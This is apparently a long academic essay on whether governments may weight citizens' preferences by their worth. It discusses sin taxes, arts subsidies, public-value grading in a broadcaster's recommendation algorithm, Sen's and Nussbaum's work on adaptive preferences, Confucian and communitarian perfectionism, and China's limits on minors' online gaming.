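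Governments may find it difficult to offset the burden of a sin tax on poor people. Lockwood and Taubinsky argue in *Regressive Sin Taxes* that transfers or changes to income tax can do this if poor people drink more because they are poor, but not if they simply have different tastes. Allcott and colleagues find that tastes seem to be the main reason. Giving more weight to poorer consumers' welfare can still raise the best tax rate if they respond more to the tax or make larger mistakes.

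Philadelphia spends part of its soda tax revenue on pre-school education. This may make the tax more popular, but Allcott and colleagues note that if such schooling is worth paying for, a city should pay for it whether or not it taxes soda.

### Paying for the arts without ranking tastes

Arts subsidies raise the opposite problem, because the people who benefit are often well off. In 2015 the Warwick Commission, an inquiry into British culture, found that the wealthiest, best educated and least ethnically diverse 8 per cent of the population accounted for at least 28 per cent of theatre attendance and 44 per cent of live music attendance. Defenders of the subsidies should be able to justify them to taxpayers who help fund theatre and live music but never attend.

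Economists usually justify arts subsidies without ranking anyone's tastes. Rushton (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Public Funding for the Arts*, explains that a town cannot sell tickets to a mural in the street, so private buyers would commission too few murals. Suppose a mural would cost each resident five dollars in tax, and some residents value it at more than that while others think it an eyesore. If its total value to all residents exceeds its total cost, the standard test recommends it, because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test does not require them to do so.

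Concert halls can sell tickets, so the argument for subsidising them depends on benefits to third parties who pay nothing. Rushton adds that the money has to increase those benefits, which a grant does not do if an orchestra spends it on unnecessary administration.

The same reasoning would support a wrestling festival ahead of a string quartet if the festival benefited bystanders more. Rushton writes that it leaves "no room for 'art for art's sake'". It also measures benefits by what people would pay, so wealthier residents' tastes count for more unless the state already distributes income well. A council wanting to fund the music school on these grounds would need evidence that it benefits people outside the school, for example through free concerts in the park.

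Thomas Nagel makes the openly perfectionist argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that society should foster what is best, and that this matters as much as spreading what is good enough. He would not let exquisite houses or haute cuisine disappear because only a few people can have them. But a taxpayer who never attends the opera could reasonably ask why he should help pay for it.

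### Dworkin's rich cultural structure

Dworkin wanted to answer this taxpayer without claiming that opera is superior. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985) he distinguished the particular works a culture contains from its structure, the shared language and forms that make such works possible. For example, a novelist can play with the conventions of the detective story only because readers know them. Dworkin thought that a structure is richer if it offers more distinct kinds of opportunity, and that people are better off when the forms of life open to them are complex and deep. He argued that because people have inherited a rich structure, they owe it to later generations to leave it at least as rich.

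Dworkin argued that the state should aim at diversity and innovation across the culture, not at excellence in particular works. He preferred subsidies that leave the choice of works to others, such as tax relief for donations. He denied that such support is paternalistic, since it gives future people more to choose from. He also doubted that the economists' test of willingness to pay could settle the matter, since the culture people grow up in shapes what they would pay for.

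Harry Brighouse examined this argument in *Neutrality, publicity, and state funding of the arts* (1995) and doubted that a neutral state could rely on it. The argument's weak point is its claim that complexity makes people better off. A member of a strict religious community may think a simple life with few temptations is best, and not want her taxes to pay for more alternatives. Dworkin could reply that she remains free to ignore them, but she might answer that people in a culture with fewer operas would likewise be free to enjoy whatever remained.

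Publicity, the requirement that a state be able to give its citizens its real reasons, makes this harder to avoid. If the council says it funds the school because richer choices make for better lives, it takes a side in her dispute with her neighbours, but if it gives a more neutral reason it does not believe, it misleads her.

In a 2012 paper, John Horton argues that liberals should not worry about subsidising opera. One reason to agree is that the stakes are small. Paying a few pounds a year for opera takes away none of a taxpayer's liberties, and she can campaign to spend the money on something else. This seems sensible for a single grant. It is less reassuring if the grants always benefit the same people, as the attendance figures suggest they might, because people who lose every such vote have better grounds for complaint than people who lose one.

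Even if Dworkin's argument succeeds, it gives the council no reason to discount the humiliation show. Like Raz's argument about an adequate range of options, it favours whatever the town lacks, which could be an inventive game show. To exclude the show, the council would have to argue that cruelty makes a culture poorer, which is a judgement about its content.

### Public value in a recommendation algorithm

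Public broadcasters face the same choice when they decide what to show first. Editors at Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public radio company, grade news items on their importance, how long they will stay relevant and how well they fulfil the company's public-service values. An algorithm uses these grades to order the items in the company's app.

A broadcaster could combine such grades with a prediction of what each person will enjoy:

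score = predicted minutes + λ × public-value grade

Suppose the algorithm predicts that a viewer will watch 10 minutes of a documentary with a grade of 4, or 18 minutes of a comedy with a grade of 1. If λ is 3, the documentary ranks first, with a score of 22 to the comedy's 21. If λ is 2, the comedy ranks first, with 20 to the documentary's 18. λ is the number of minutes of viewing the broadcaster will give up for one more point of public value, so it plays the same role as the officials' extra £5.

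Whoever sets λ needs to know what a point measures. In *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that public broadcasters struggled to turn their values into something a recommendation system could measure. Viewing time is much easier to measure, so a broadcaster that evaluates its system mainly by viewing time may gradually lower λ without anyone deciding that public value matters less.

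### Which of these policies rest on worth?

One way to tell whether a policy is perfectionist is to imagine that everyone is well informed, keeps to their own plans and pays for any costs they impose on others. If a government would still keep the policy, the policy probably relies on something like the worth of people's preferences.

Under these conditions, a sugar tax would fall to zero, except for any portion meant only to raise money. The tax corrects how strongly people want a drink but still gives that want full weight, much as Harsanyi's correction for error does. It is therefore a poor precedent for discounting preferences by their worth, even though its supporters sometimes talk as if sweet drinks were contemptible. A mural or concert that benefits passers-by could keep its subsidy, but only because they value it.

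The £5 subsidy for each concert visit would survive, though not always for perfectionist reasons. If officials pay it because they believe music is good for people whether or not they want it, the subsidy is perfectionist. If residents voted for it because they feel attached to their town's orchestra, as Musgrave's remarks about community values would allow, it reflects another of their preferences, and they need not claim that it improves anyone's life. Dworkin's subsidies would also survive. They depend on a judgement about what makes lives better, but a thin one, since it favours a wide range of options without ranking them.

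Public-value grades vary more in whether they rank preferences by worth. A broadcaster may put accurate election news first because voters need it, whatever their idea of a good life. But if it puts a string quartet above a game show because the quartet is finer, it is ranking preferences by worth.

Arts councils often do the same, even if a neutral argument sets their budget. An argument from spillovers or cultural richness may justify a million pounds for music, but when twenty ensembles apply and there is money for five, a panel usually has to decide which are good. This is probably the closest existing precedent for weighting preferences by worth, but it is a precedent for giving excellent things extra support, and does little to help a council justify a weight below 1 for the humiliation show.

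## Capabilities and adaptive preferences

A council can also go wrong by giving people only what they ask for when they ask for little. The economist Amartya Sen argued that an institution that adds up satisfied preferences will give the least to people who have learned to expect the least. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting to poor or unjust circumstances.

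Sen proposed judging how people are doing by their functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A woman who fasts for religious reasons and a woman who has no food are both undernourished, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

### What the widows reported

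Sen's best-known evidence is a public health institute's survey of an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". The figure for widowers was 45.6 per cent according to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, and 48.5 per cent according to Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). Yet the widows were generally less healthy and worse nourished.

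Suppose officials can open one clinic, either for fifty widows or for fifty widowers, and either group would gain equally in health. If each widower wants it with strength 4 and each widow with strength 1, the totals are 200 for the men and 50 for the women. Every preference has a weight of 1, but the sum favours the men because they expect more. In *One man's rags are another man's riches*, Burchardt (2004) argues that if satisfaction depends on expectations, and expectations depend on how rich or deprived a person has been, then satisfaction cannot be an independent test of whether the original distribution was fair.

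The survey is only indirect evidence about preferences, since a widow could call her health good and still want a clinic. It also doesn't show that poor people usually become content. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, especially when their poverty was deeper, and they showed little sign of getting used to it while it lasted.

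Many of these Germans had presumably been better off before, whereas Sen was concerned with women who had been deprived all their lives. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation covers several quite different processes, so the German result may not apply to those women. But the result does suggest that officials should not assume that people who have become poor no longer mind being poor.

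### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster modelled adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the preference arose, because the fox changes his mind without noticing and only because the grapes are out of reach. He would not object if the fox had deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit he could reach, or had tasted the grapes and disliked them.

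This account does not require a judgement of worth. Suppose a resident once longed to play the violin, found no teacher in town and came to think of music as a waste of time. The council could disregard her contempt for the music school because of how she came to feel it, without deciding whether music is better than the humiliation show.

Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns too many preferences. Children stop wanting to fly, and she herself gave up hoping to become a great opera singer. People make such adjustments to what is possible without planning to, and they are usually better off for it. Elster's account also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished,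 and they had never wished for anything better, so they had no earlier desire to give up.

Not all of Sen's examples involve self-deception. As Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), the beggars and dominated housewives Sen describes often know that they are suffering and work hard to suppress it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt hoped to correct distorted desires without relying on values. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person reflects repeatedly on the facts, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt thought this would remove an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people learn that aversion from their culture rather than from experience. Nussbaum replies that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and care about the poor. A therapist who wanted to remove the aversion but keep these attitudes would need a view about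 which attitudes were good.

### Jayamma and the list of capabilities

Nussbaum therefore judges a preference by what it is for. She lists central capabilities that she thinks people need whatever else they value, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, political liberties and play. Like objective-list theory, her approach names goods directly, but the goods are opportunities, and she thinks a government should bring everyone up to a threshold of each one. A habituated preference to go without an item on the list "will not count in the social choice function", while an equally habituated preference to have it will. In the council's terms, the first preference gets a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1.

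Nussbaum's main example is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She firmly defended her bodily integrity, but she did not protest about the pay or the housework, and Nussbaum reports that Jayamma thought neither was wrong. If only existing preferences counted, her acceptance would be a reason to leave things as they were, but Nussbaum holds that this acceptance does not weaken Jayamma's claim to equal treatment.

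Disregarding Jayamma's acceptance entitles her to more than she asks for, whereas discounting the viewers' preference leaves them with less than they ask for, so she has less reason to feel overruled. She could still end up worse off, for instance if the owner responded to an equal-pay law by hiring fewer women, so her opinion of the remedy should carry some weight.

Nussbaum gives people's desires a supporting role. Women who learn to read, or to stand up to violence at home, do not want to go back, and she thinks this counts in favour of her list of capabilities. Some women return to traditional lives, but she argues that they rarely want to deny others the choice. For example, Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman, regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory.

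Nussbaum's appeal to the judgment of women who have learned to read resembles Mill's test of competent judges and has some of the same weaknesses, since learning to read may change what a woman values. But Nussbaum's judges come from the deprived group itself, so their verdict is harder to dismiss as the taste of a privileged class. Her evidence is mostly individual stories and conversations, which don't show how often people reject a capability after trying it.

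### Was Jayamma making the best of a bad bargain?

Jayamma may have kept quiet because protest was useless. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* contrasts Nussbaum's account with Harriet Baber's, which is based on rational choice under constraint. On an account like Baber's, a woman who accepts a bad bargain may prefer it only to her other options. Suppose Jayamma values equal pay at 10, her existing pay at 4 and losing her job at 0. Staying at the kiln shows only that she prefers her existing pay to losing her job. Officials who asked her about all three would learn that she wanted equal pay, and could count that preference in full without consulting a list of capabilities.

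This is a good reason not to infer what people want from what they put up with. It may even explain much of Jayamma's behaviour, since Nussbaum says Jayamma knew how things were and saw no point in getting upset. But it would not apply to a woman who, when asked, sincerely said she saw nothing wrong with earning less than a man.

Constraint may not explain every case of acceptance either. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after gaining access to small loans, which were supposed to give them more power. It appeals to people's need for recognition to explain this preference, arguing that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's does so. A woman might, for example, fear losing her neighbours' respect if she stopped deferring to her husband.

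*Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. The survey measured outsiders' judgments, so it is not evidence of what women in her position want.

### Khader's perfectionist definition

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences as deprived people's preferences that perpetuate their deprivation. She is openly perfectionist, because she identifies these preferences by their conflict with basic flourishing. She accepts that people can make reasonable choices under constraint and still have adaptive preferences. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she wants a definition that does not question oppressed people's autonomy or blame their cultures for their limited options.

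A widow in Bengal might eat less so that her children can eat more, because she loves them or because she will need them to look after her later. Khader thinks such a preference can be a rational response to deprivation, though it leaves the widow malnourished.

Khader also requires deliberation before anyone intervenes. A development worker who suspects an adaptive preference should discuss it with the people concerned, find out what they gain from the arrangement and ask whether it damages their flourishing. They should then decide together what, if anything, to change. The widow might need more food for the whole household, and a campaign telling her to put herself first could make things worse.

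Deliberation is a sensible protection against misreading an unfamiliar way of life. It is weaker when the worker asking the questions also controls the aid, because a woman who needs the money may say whatever she thinks the worker wants to hear. It also doesn't settle what happens if the two sides still disagree about flourishing.

### What a person wants and what she is owed

Begon argues that philosophers use "adaptive" in two senses. A preference is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and reached them, but nobody owes him grapes, so his preference is only well-being adaptive. The widow who feeds her children first may be serving her own interests as well as she can, but her choice does not reduce her claim to food, or any other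 widow's, so her preference is only justice adaptive.

An institution can disregard a preference when deciding what people are owed without calling the person who holds it irrational. Begon would disregard a preference to forgo a capability if the person formed it without having that capability. If someone joins a religious order after having other options, their rejection of material comfort may be reliable. A woman in a patriarchal society who never had such options may want the same austere life, but her preference is poor evidence that people are not entitled to more.

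Begon developed this test partly in reply to the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. Barnes argued that Nussbaum has to dismiss the views of disabled people who value their lives as they are, because Nussbaum's list implies that they lack basic goods such as physical health. Begon also sees a risk of circularity. If the list rests on agreement among people with reliable preferences, and preferences are reliable only when they favour the list, then nobody can count as a dissenter. Begon's test requires people to have had a capability, but it doesn't require them to value it.

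Begon argues that many disabled people have the central capabilities, or would have them if society were better arranged. A deaf person can use her senses without using all five, and other people's arrangements often shut her out of work or education. Some conditions, such as chronic pain or severe paralysis, take away a central capability whatever society does. In these cases, Begon would exclude the person's preference from decisions about what everyone is owed, but she denies that this casts doubt on the person's rationality.

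Begon's test avoids circularity but seems to favour the majority. A man paralysed from birth cannot help to remove mobility from the list, because he has never had it, yet people who have always walked can help to keep it there, although they have never lived without it. A fairer procedure might give particular weight to people who have lived both with and without mobility.

### Is the approach perfectionist?

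Nussbaum says the state should secure capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them. A citizen with enough food may fast, and one who is free to marry may stay celibate. In the early 1990s she based her list of capabilities on an account of what makes a life human, which she called "Aristotelian essentialism". She later presented her approach as a form of political liberalism, which people with different views of the good life could endorse for political purposes.

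*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) argues that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences remains perfectionist because of what it takes to have a capability. Nussbaum thinks a woman has the full capability to read only if she has learned to read and can get books, so having a capability depends partly on the person herself. Terlazzo then considers the capability to care about others. A man brought up to think only of himself may be unable to care about them, because he sees no value in it. If people must value some capabilities in order to have them, the state has not secured those capabilities until people accept that they are good.

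The argument works better for some capabilities than for others. A literate woman with a shelf of books can read even if she thinks reading is pointless. For most capabilities on her list, Nussbaum could require only that people be able to see an option as open to them, not that they value it.

In Terlazzo's other, more troubling example, two women have both reflected for years and believe that girls should not go to school. One went to school, and the other's family kept her at home. If Nussbaum treats a preference as adaptive because of both its content and its origin in deprivation, the first woman's view may count, but the second woman's can never count unless she changes it. The second woman therefore loses a say as an adult because of an injustice she suffered as a child. Begon's test offers a solution, since her view could count once she had a real opportunity for education and still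 rejected it.

Terlazzo would call a preference adaptive only if the person would be very unlikely to have it after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list would then indicate what might be obstructing that reflection, not what is good. This avoids judging worth, but officials would have to predict what people would want in conditions they have never known, and their own values would probably influence the prediction. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon instead describes capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain parts of life, rather than to perform valuable functionings. An asexual person could then have control over her sexual life without the state implying that she is missing something valuable.

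These revisions make the approach less perfectionist, but it still depends on a judgement about which opportunities matter. A state that guarantees people a chance to learn to read, but not a chance to count grass, must judge the first more important. Nussbaum's version is perfectionist at least in that limited sense, because she holds that the central capabilities have value in themselves and make a life "fully human". Unlike a worth filter, it does not rank what people do with their opportunities.

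### Does the diagnosis insult poor women?

Begon describes a backlash against Western feminists who treat women in poor countries as "dupes of patriarchy". The philosopher Alison Jaggar objects that Nussbaum and Susan Okin unwittingly imply that local traditions are the main source of harm to these women, that those traditions are independent of what Western countries do, and that Western cultures treat women more justly.

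Nussbaum replies that criticism of adapted preferences was also used against colonial rule. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that Indians had acquired the mentality of a good country-house servant, whose greatest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. But Nehru was criticising his own people, including himself. An official who says the same of another group should have evidence from its members.

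Nussbaum reports that after a government programme in Andhra Pradesh, women demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When she asked what had changed most, they answered immediately, "We are cleaner now." Their answer makes it harder to claim that the programme imposed a foreign standard on them.

It does not answer Jaggar, whose objection concerns who is responsible for the deprivation. Even if tradition taught Jayamma to accept low pay, the kiln's owner profited from it, and foreign buyers or lenders may contribute to poverty elsewhere. Officials who focus only on women's attitudes may overlook these people.

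### From the brick kiln to the television

Nussbaum's argument is about basic political principles, and she allows that preferences may be a useful guide in other decisions. People who enjoy the humiliation show are not asking to go without health, education or a vote. If everyone in the town is above the threshold for every central capability, her approach gives the council no reason to discount the preference for the show, which still wins by 120 to 100.

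If some residents are below a threshold, the list of capabilities works more like a set of rights than a set of weights. Suppose the music school were also the only place where forty poor children could learn to read. The council would owe them the school even if a million viewers wanted the show. The children's claim would be just as strong against a better show, so the council would not have to judge this one worthless.

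A viewer who has hardly ever heard live music might say he doesn't miss it. What he says could be a poor guide to his interests, and the council might invite him to a concert. But Begon does not think a preference for a life without music raises any question of justice, so her account gives the council no reason to set his preference aside.

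## Confucian and communitarian perfectionism

A council that asks only what each viewer gains from the humiliation show may overlook the show's effect on how residents treat one another. That effect is a central concern for Confucians and communitarians. Confucianism is an ethical and political tradition that began in China more than 2,500 years ago and emphasizes virtue and family relationships. Communitarians are philosophers who argued from the late 1970s onwards that liberals neglect the communities that give people their values, though some of these philosophers resisted the label.

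A perfectionism that starts from relationships changes which preferences look worthless. Suppose a woman watches the show every week to keep her elderly father company, while a man watches it to avoid talking to his. A council that values family ties has more reason to count her preference than his, so it would find it harder to defend giving all sixty viewers' preferences the same weight. It would also lose Raz's main argument against coercion, which depends on autonomy, and would need another reason to limit force.

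### Chan's moderate perfectionism

Joseph Chan's *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) adapts Confucianism to modern societies whose members hold many different beliefs. According to Wall's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Chan includes material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous relationships in the good life. Traditional Confucians had little room for personal autonomy. Chan adds it because people who move often, face rapid technological change and mix with other cultures have to make more choices for themselves. Raz also tied the value of autonomy to modern conditions, but Chan adds autonomy to an ideal that already centres on virtue. *Democracy without Autonomy* (Chiu 2017) disputes Chan's account of the role autonomy plays in his own theory.

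In *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society*, Mang (2017) explains that Chan rejects both neutrality and "extreme" perfectionism, under which a state bases its policies on a complete doctrine of how to live. Chan's moderate state relies on piecemeal judgements that most people find convincing whatever else they believe. These judgements may concern virtues such as courage, goods such as friendship and knowledge, or particular ways of life, such as drug addiction. The state acts on them mainly through taxes and subsidies, seldom through prison, and works with voluntary groups that know what citizens need.

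Chan's main reason for moderation is civility, an attitude of concern for what citizens have in common even when they disagree. For example, officials who want to promote filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, could argue that many old people are lonely and that their children are well placed to help. They should not argue that Confucianism requires filial piety, because they would be asking Christians and atheists to accept the authority of a doctrine they reject. Citizens would then accept or reject Confucian ideas one policy at a time.

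The council could defend the music school in this way, since few residents would deny that children benefit from making friends and learning to play together. To discount preferences for the show, it would need a more specific judgement, such as that people who enjoy watching humiliation become worse friends. Most of the sixty viewers would presumably reject that, so Chan's method supports the school much better than it supports the discount.

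### Do these judgements need a doctrine behind them?

Wall doubts that Confucian values can guide policy once Chan separates them from Confucian doctrine. Benevolence, righteousness and harmony are vague, and the tradition gives them their content. An official guided only by the word "harmony" could justify funding a mediation service or breaking up a protest. Wall also denies that a perfectionist with a complete doctrine must try to impose all of it. Confucianism values civility, so a faithful Confucian would compromise with people who disagree.

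In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang replies that the dispute is about which shared rules citizens should follow when they justify political power to one another. However civil a doctrine is, nobody can expect all citizens to accept it. But citizens can have good reasons to value civility and friendship without agreeing on a complete philosophical defence of either. Mang considers whether officials could ask citizens to accept only the less controversial parts of a doctrine and keep quiet about the rest. He doubts this could work, and adds that Rawls would reject the concealment.

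This answers Wall's point about civility but not his point about content. Mang avoids the problem of content only by relying on very general goods, such as deep personal relationships, and giving up the promotion of distinctively Confucian ones. He argues that filial piety, as Confucians understand it, is more than parental care and mutual respect, and that many people in the West value such care and respect without valuing filial piety. Chan's state therefore may not promote it.

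Chan answered with his "participant approach", in which people from any background can debate and revise a Confucian value until others see its importance, and the state may then promote it. Mang thinks it premature to assume such debates will succeed. He also rejects a proposal to support the values of many religions and traditions in turn, because their beliefs conflict and the state would probably offend everyone. That prediction seems too pessimistic for small gestures. If a town supports several religious festivals, residents can enjoy them without thinking the council endorses every religion.

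Tahzib makes a different criticism. He shares the aim of doing without a complete doctrine, but says that moderate perfectionists have not explained what they mean when they claim that no reasonable person could reject their judgements. Surveying all reasonable people would be daunting, so he relies instead on his stipulated definition of a reasonable citizen. Mang objects that this risks being circular, since it persuades only people who already agree.

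Mang also withdraws his earlier claim that some judgements about the good are beyond reasonable rejection. He now requires them to be sound, widely accepted and not highly controversial. Without the soundness requirement, officials could act on a popular racial prejudice. But requiring wide acceptance disadvantages minorities. If most residents wrongly think a minority's music is noise, a council is not allowed to rely on the music's value until they change their minds.

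### Kim's public-reason Confucianism

The political theorist Sungmoon Kim takes the opposite view of filial piety. In *Two Kinds of Confucian Perfectionism*, the introduction to his book *Public Reason Confucianism*, Kim (2016) argues that Confucian values make sense only as a group. Filial piety belongs with respect for elders, ritual propriety and ancestor worship, and a state that detached it from them would change its meaning. Kim calls this the intelligibility condition. His continuity condition limits the state to values that are rooted in the tradition and that East Asian citizens still practise, whatever their private religions. "Public reason" here means the reasoning citizens share when they decide political questions together, and Kim thinks Confucian habits still shape it in countries such as South Korea.

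The state could therefore give a lower tax rate to people who live with or support their aged parents, and could teach Confucian virtues in public schools. But Kim requires that citizens control the state democratically, and he values their political equality for its own sake. He criticises Confucians who would let an unelected chamber of the wise and virtuous share power, including Chan, who proposes such a chamber partly to educate citizens.

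Kim also doubts that Chan's subsidies and tax breaks are non-coercive, because people who cannot claim them still have to pay for them. A woman who has broken off contact with an abusive father would help to fund her neighbours' tax relief. Mang would reply, as he did about taxing the hermit, that such coercion is only indirect. He seems right about the amount of force, but the tax break may also imply that she has failed in a duty when she had good reason to leave. A fair version would therefore need an exception for people like her.

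Kim also objects that Chan's civility leads back to neutrality, because both require people to offer reasons that others can share. Mang answers that this depends on how one understands civility. Rawls treated it as a moral duty that citizens must not violate. A perfectionist could treat it as an important value and weigh it against others, although it would then protect dissenters less reliably.

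### When the tradition is unjust

Kim's discussion of South Korean law shows how he would deal with traditions that wrong some of their members. The Civil Code placed families under a legal head and treated sons better than daughters and husbands better than wives. Defenders regarded this system as part of Korea's Confucian heritage, but the Constitutional Court rejected it, and Kim supports the decision. He also discusses a case about whether women could be equal members of their clan organisations. He holds that traditional associations may keep their own ways as long as they do not seriously infringe constitutional principles.

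Kim is more selective about the criminal law. South Korea bars people from filing criminal complaints against their parents and grandparents, and punishes some crimes against those relatives more severely. Kim welcomes laws that strengthen family bonds, but he rejects giving elders more protection than their children because he is committed to equality. A rule against complaints seems hard to defend even if it applies to everyone in the family, since it could leave victims of abuse without help.

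In these cases, the reasons for correcting the tradition come mostly from equality, but Kim argues that Confucianism still affects the remedy. He would extend the standing and duties of a filial child to daughters instead of replacing filial piety with a liberal ideal of the family. This could make reform easier to accept, but even if sons and daughters have an equal duty to care for their parents, women may still do most of the caring unless the state also changes how that work is divided.

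### Huang on how people treat others

Huang Yong, in *自由主义的中立性、国家完善论和儒家思想* ("Liberal Neutrality, State Perfectionism and Confucianism"), thinks Western perfectionists have wrongly centred their dispute with liberals on conduct that mainly affects the person concerned, such as taking drugs or enjoying art. Liberals have never been neutral about how people treat others, but Huang objects that they leave the state little to do except forbid harm and punish offenders. Confucians also want the state to encourage people to do good.

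Huang relies on a passage in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. According to the passage, people whose rulers guide them by regulations and punishments will avoid trouble but have no sense of shame, while those guided by virtue and ritual will have a sense of shame and correct themselves. Fear of prison can stop a man from hitting his neighbour without making him any less cruel. Huang therefore recommends moral example by leaders, rules of courtesy, and poetry and music that stir good feelings. Punishment remains a last resort, meant to reform the offender. This argument limits coercion without relying on autonomy, but the limit is practical and would weaken if punishment turned out to improve people's characters.

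Huang's distinctive argument separates two pastimes that theories of individual flourishing tend to treat alike. It gives the council no reason to discount the grass-counter's preference, because he bothers nobody. But the humiliation show may teach its viewers to enjoy other people's distress, which gives the council a reason to care even if the viewers bear nobody ill will now. Harsanyi would exclude only malice that already exists. To act on Huang's reason, the council would need evidence that the show changes how people behave.

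Huang's proposals also carry a risk of censorship. He would let the government support films that move people morally and suppress those that tend to incite violence, and officials could easily stretch either category. The stress on moral example gives some protection in principle. When a minister worried about thieves, Confucius told him that people would not steal, even for a reward, if he were less greedy himself. But a corrupt official will not hold himself to that standard, so citizens need some way to remove him.

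Huang hopes that perfectionism about people's own lives is correct, but finds the existing arguments for it unconvincing. In Wall's example, a friend offers a man $50 to visit a natural park. Huang revises it so that the friend first takes the $50 from the man's own pocket, which is closer to what a state does, since its money comes from its citizens. He also objects that perfectionists move too quickly from claims about children to claims about adults. Liberals never objected to schools teaching music and not drug-taking, because children cannot yet judge such things well.

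### Taylor on judging one's own desires

Communitarians connect shared life to judgements of worth in a different way. Charles Taylor, in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), observed that people sometimes compare their desires by more than strength. Someone choosing between two holidays may ask only which she wants more, but a person who resists the urge to take revenge because she thinks it petty is judging the desire itself. Taylor used the term "strong evaluation" for judging one's own desires as higher or lower, noble or base. He thought people learn the language for such judgements from others, so a community helps to form even its members' private ideals.

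This fills a gap in Goodin's case for following a person's wish to be rid of a taste even when the wish is weaker than the taste. Taylor could say that a viewer who finds her enjoyment of the show contemptible is judging its worth, and that this judgement differs in kind from another desire. The council would then have a reason to discount her preference for the show, but not the preference of a viewer who sees nothing wrong with it.

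In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. If freedom depended only on the number of restrictions, Albania might count as the freer country, which is absurd because worship matters far more to people than driving without stopping. Taylor also argued that people can be wrong about which of their purposes matter most, but he denied that officials therefore know better. His argument supports giving interests unequal weights, but it doesn't give officials the authority to set those weights against people's considered judgement.

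Taylor gave communities more authority in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), where he defended Quebec's efforts to keep French alive for future generations, such as restricting access to English-language public schools. He thought a liberal society could pursue such a goal if it protected fundamental rights and respected those who did not share it. An immigrant family that wanted an English school would still lose that choice. Its preference gives way to a shared good rather than to a worth filter, since nobody need think an English education worthless. A council that ranks preferences by a community's goals can therefore override worthwhile preferences.

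### MacIntyre and Sandel

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), located worth in practices, complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. He imagined a child who plays chess only for the sweets an adult gives him, with more if he wins. Sweets are external to chess, since the child could get them in other ways, and he has every reason to cheat for them. If he comes to value the analytical skill and competitive intensity of chess, which are goods internal to the practice, he would defeat only himself by cheating.

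Playing music clearly qualifies as a practice, and making television may too, but passively watching the show probably doesn't. This distinction gives the council a more informative reason to fund the school than the claim that music is finer. But it doesn't settle whether a practice is good. MacIntyre allowed that some practices might be evil, so a community could admire the skill of the show's producers and still condemn what they make. He also distrusted the modern state to protect shared goods and looked to small local communities instead. A town of a hundred people is closer to what he had in mind than a national ministry is.

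Michael Sandel argues that citizens have to debate worth openly, and in *Justice* (2009) he used same-sex marriage as an example. A state could recognise marriages only between men and women, recognise same-sex marriages too, or stop recognising any. Sandel argued that an appeal to free choice alone cannot justify recognising both kinds of marriage, because it gives no reason for the state to honour some relationships and not others. Citizens have to debate what marriage is for and whether same-sex couples fulfil that purpose. A neutralist could answer that equal access to an existing legal status is enough, whatever each citizen thinks marriage honours.

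In the 1998 preface to *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, Sandel distinguished between protest marches by the worth of their causes. He compared neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, an Illinois town where many Holocaust survivors lived, with Martin Luther King's civil rights marchers in the segregated South. He did not think a community's shared values settle what is just. If they decided who could march, segregationists could have kept King out.

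This lets a dissenter appeal to something better than local opinion, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Segregationist officials were sure that their cause was worthy, which is why many liberals prefer rights that hold no matter who wins the argument. In the town, a public debate about worth would let the show's viewers defend it, and since they are the majority, they could vote to keep its weight at 1.

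### China's limits on minors' gaming

China's limits on online gaming are a test of whether a state can steer people away from a pastime. From November 2019, the National Press and Publication Administration limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with no play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also capped their spending and required players to register under their real names. In 2021 it restricted under-18s further, allowing them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

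In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and colleagues studied the 2019 rules using more than 7 billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts in tens of thousands of games. After the rules began, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio below 2 would be too small to matter, so they reported no meaningful increase and no credible evidence of a reduction. A further analysis of the 2021 change gave a similar result.

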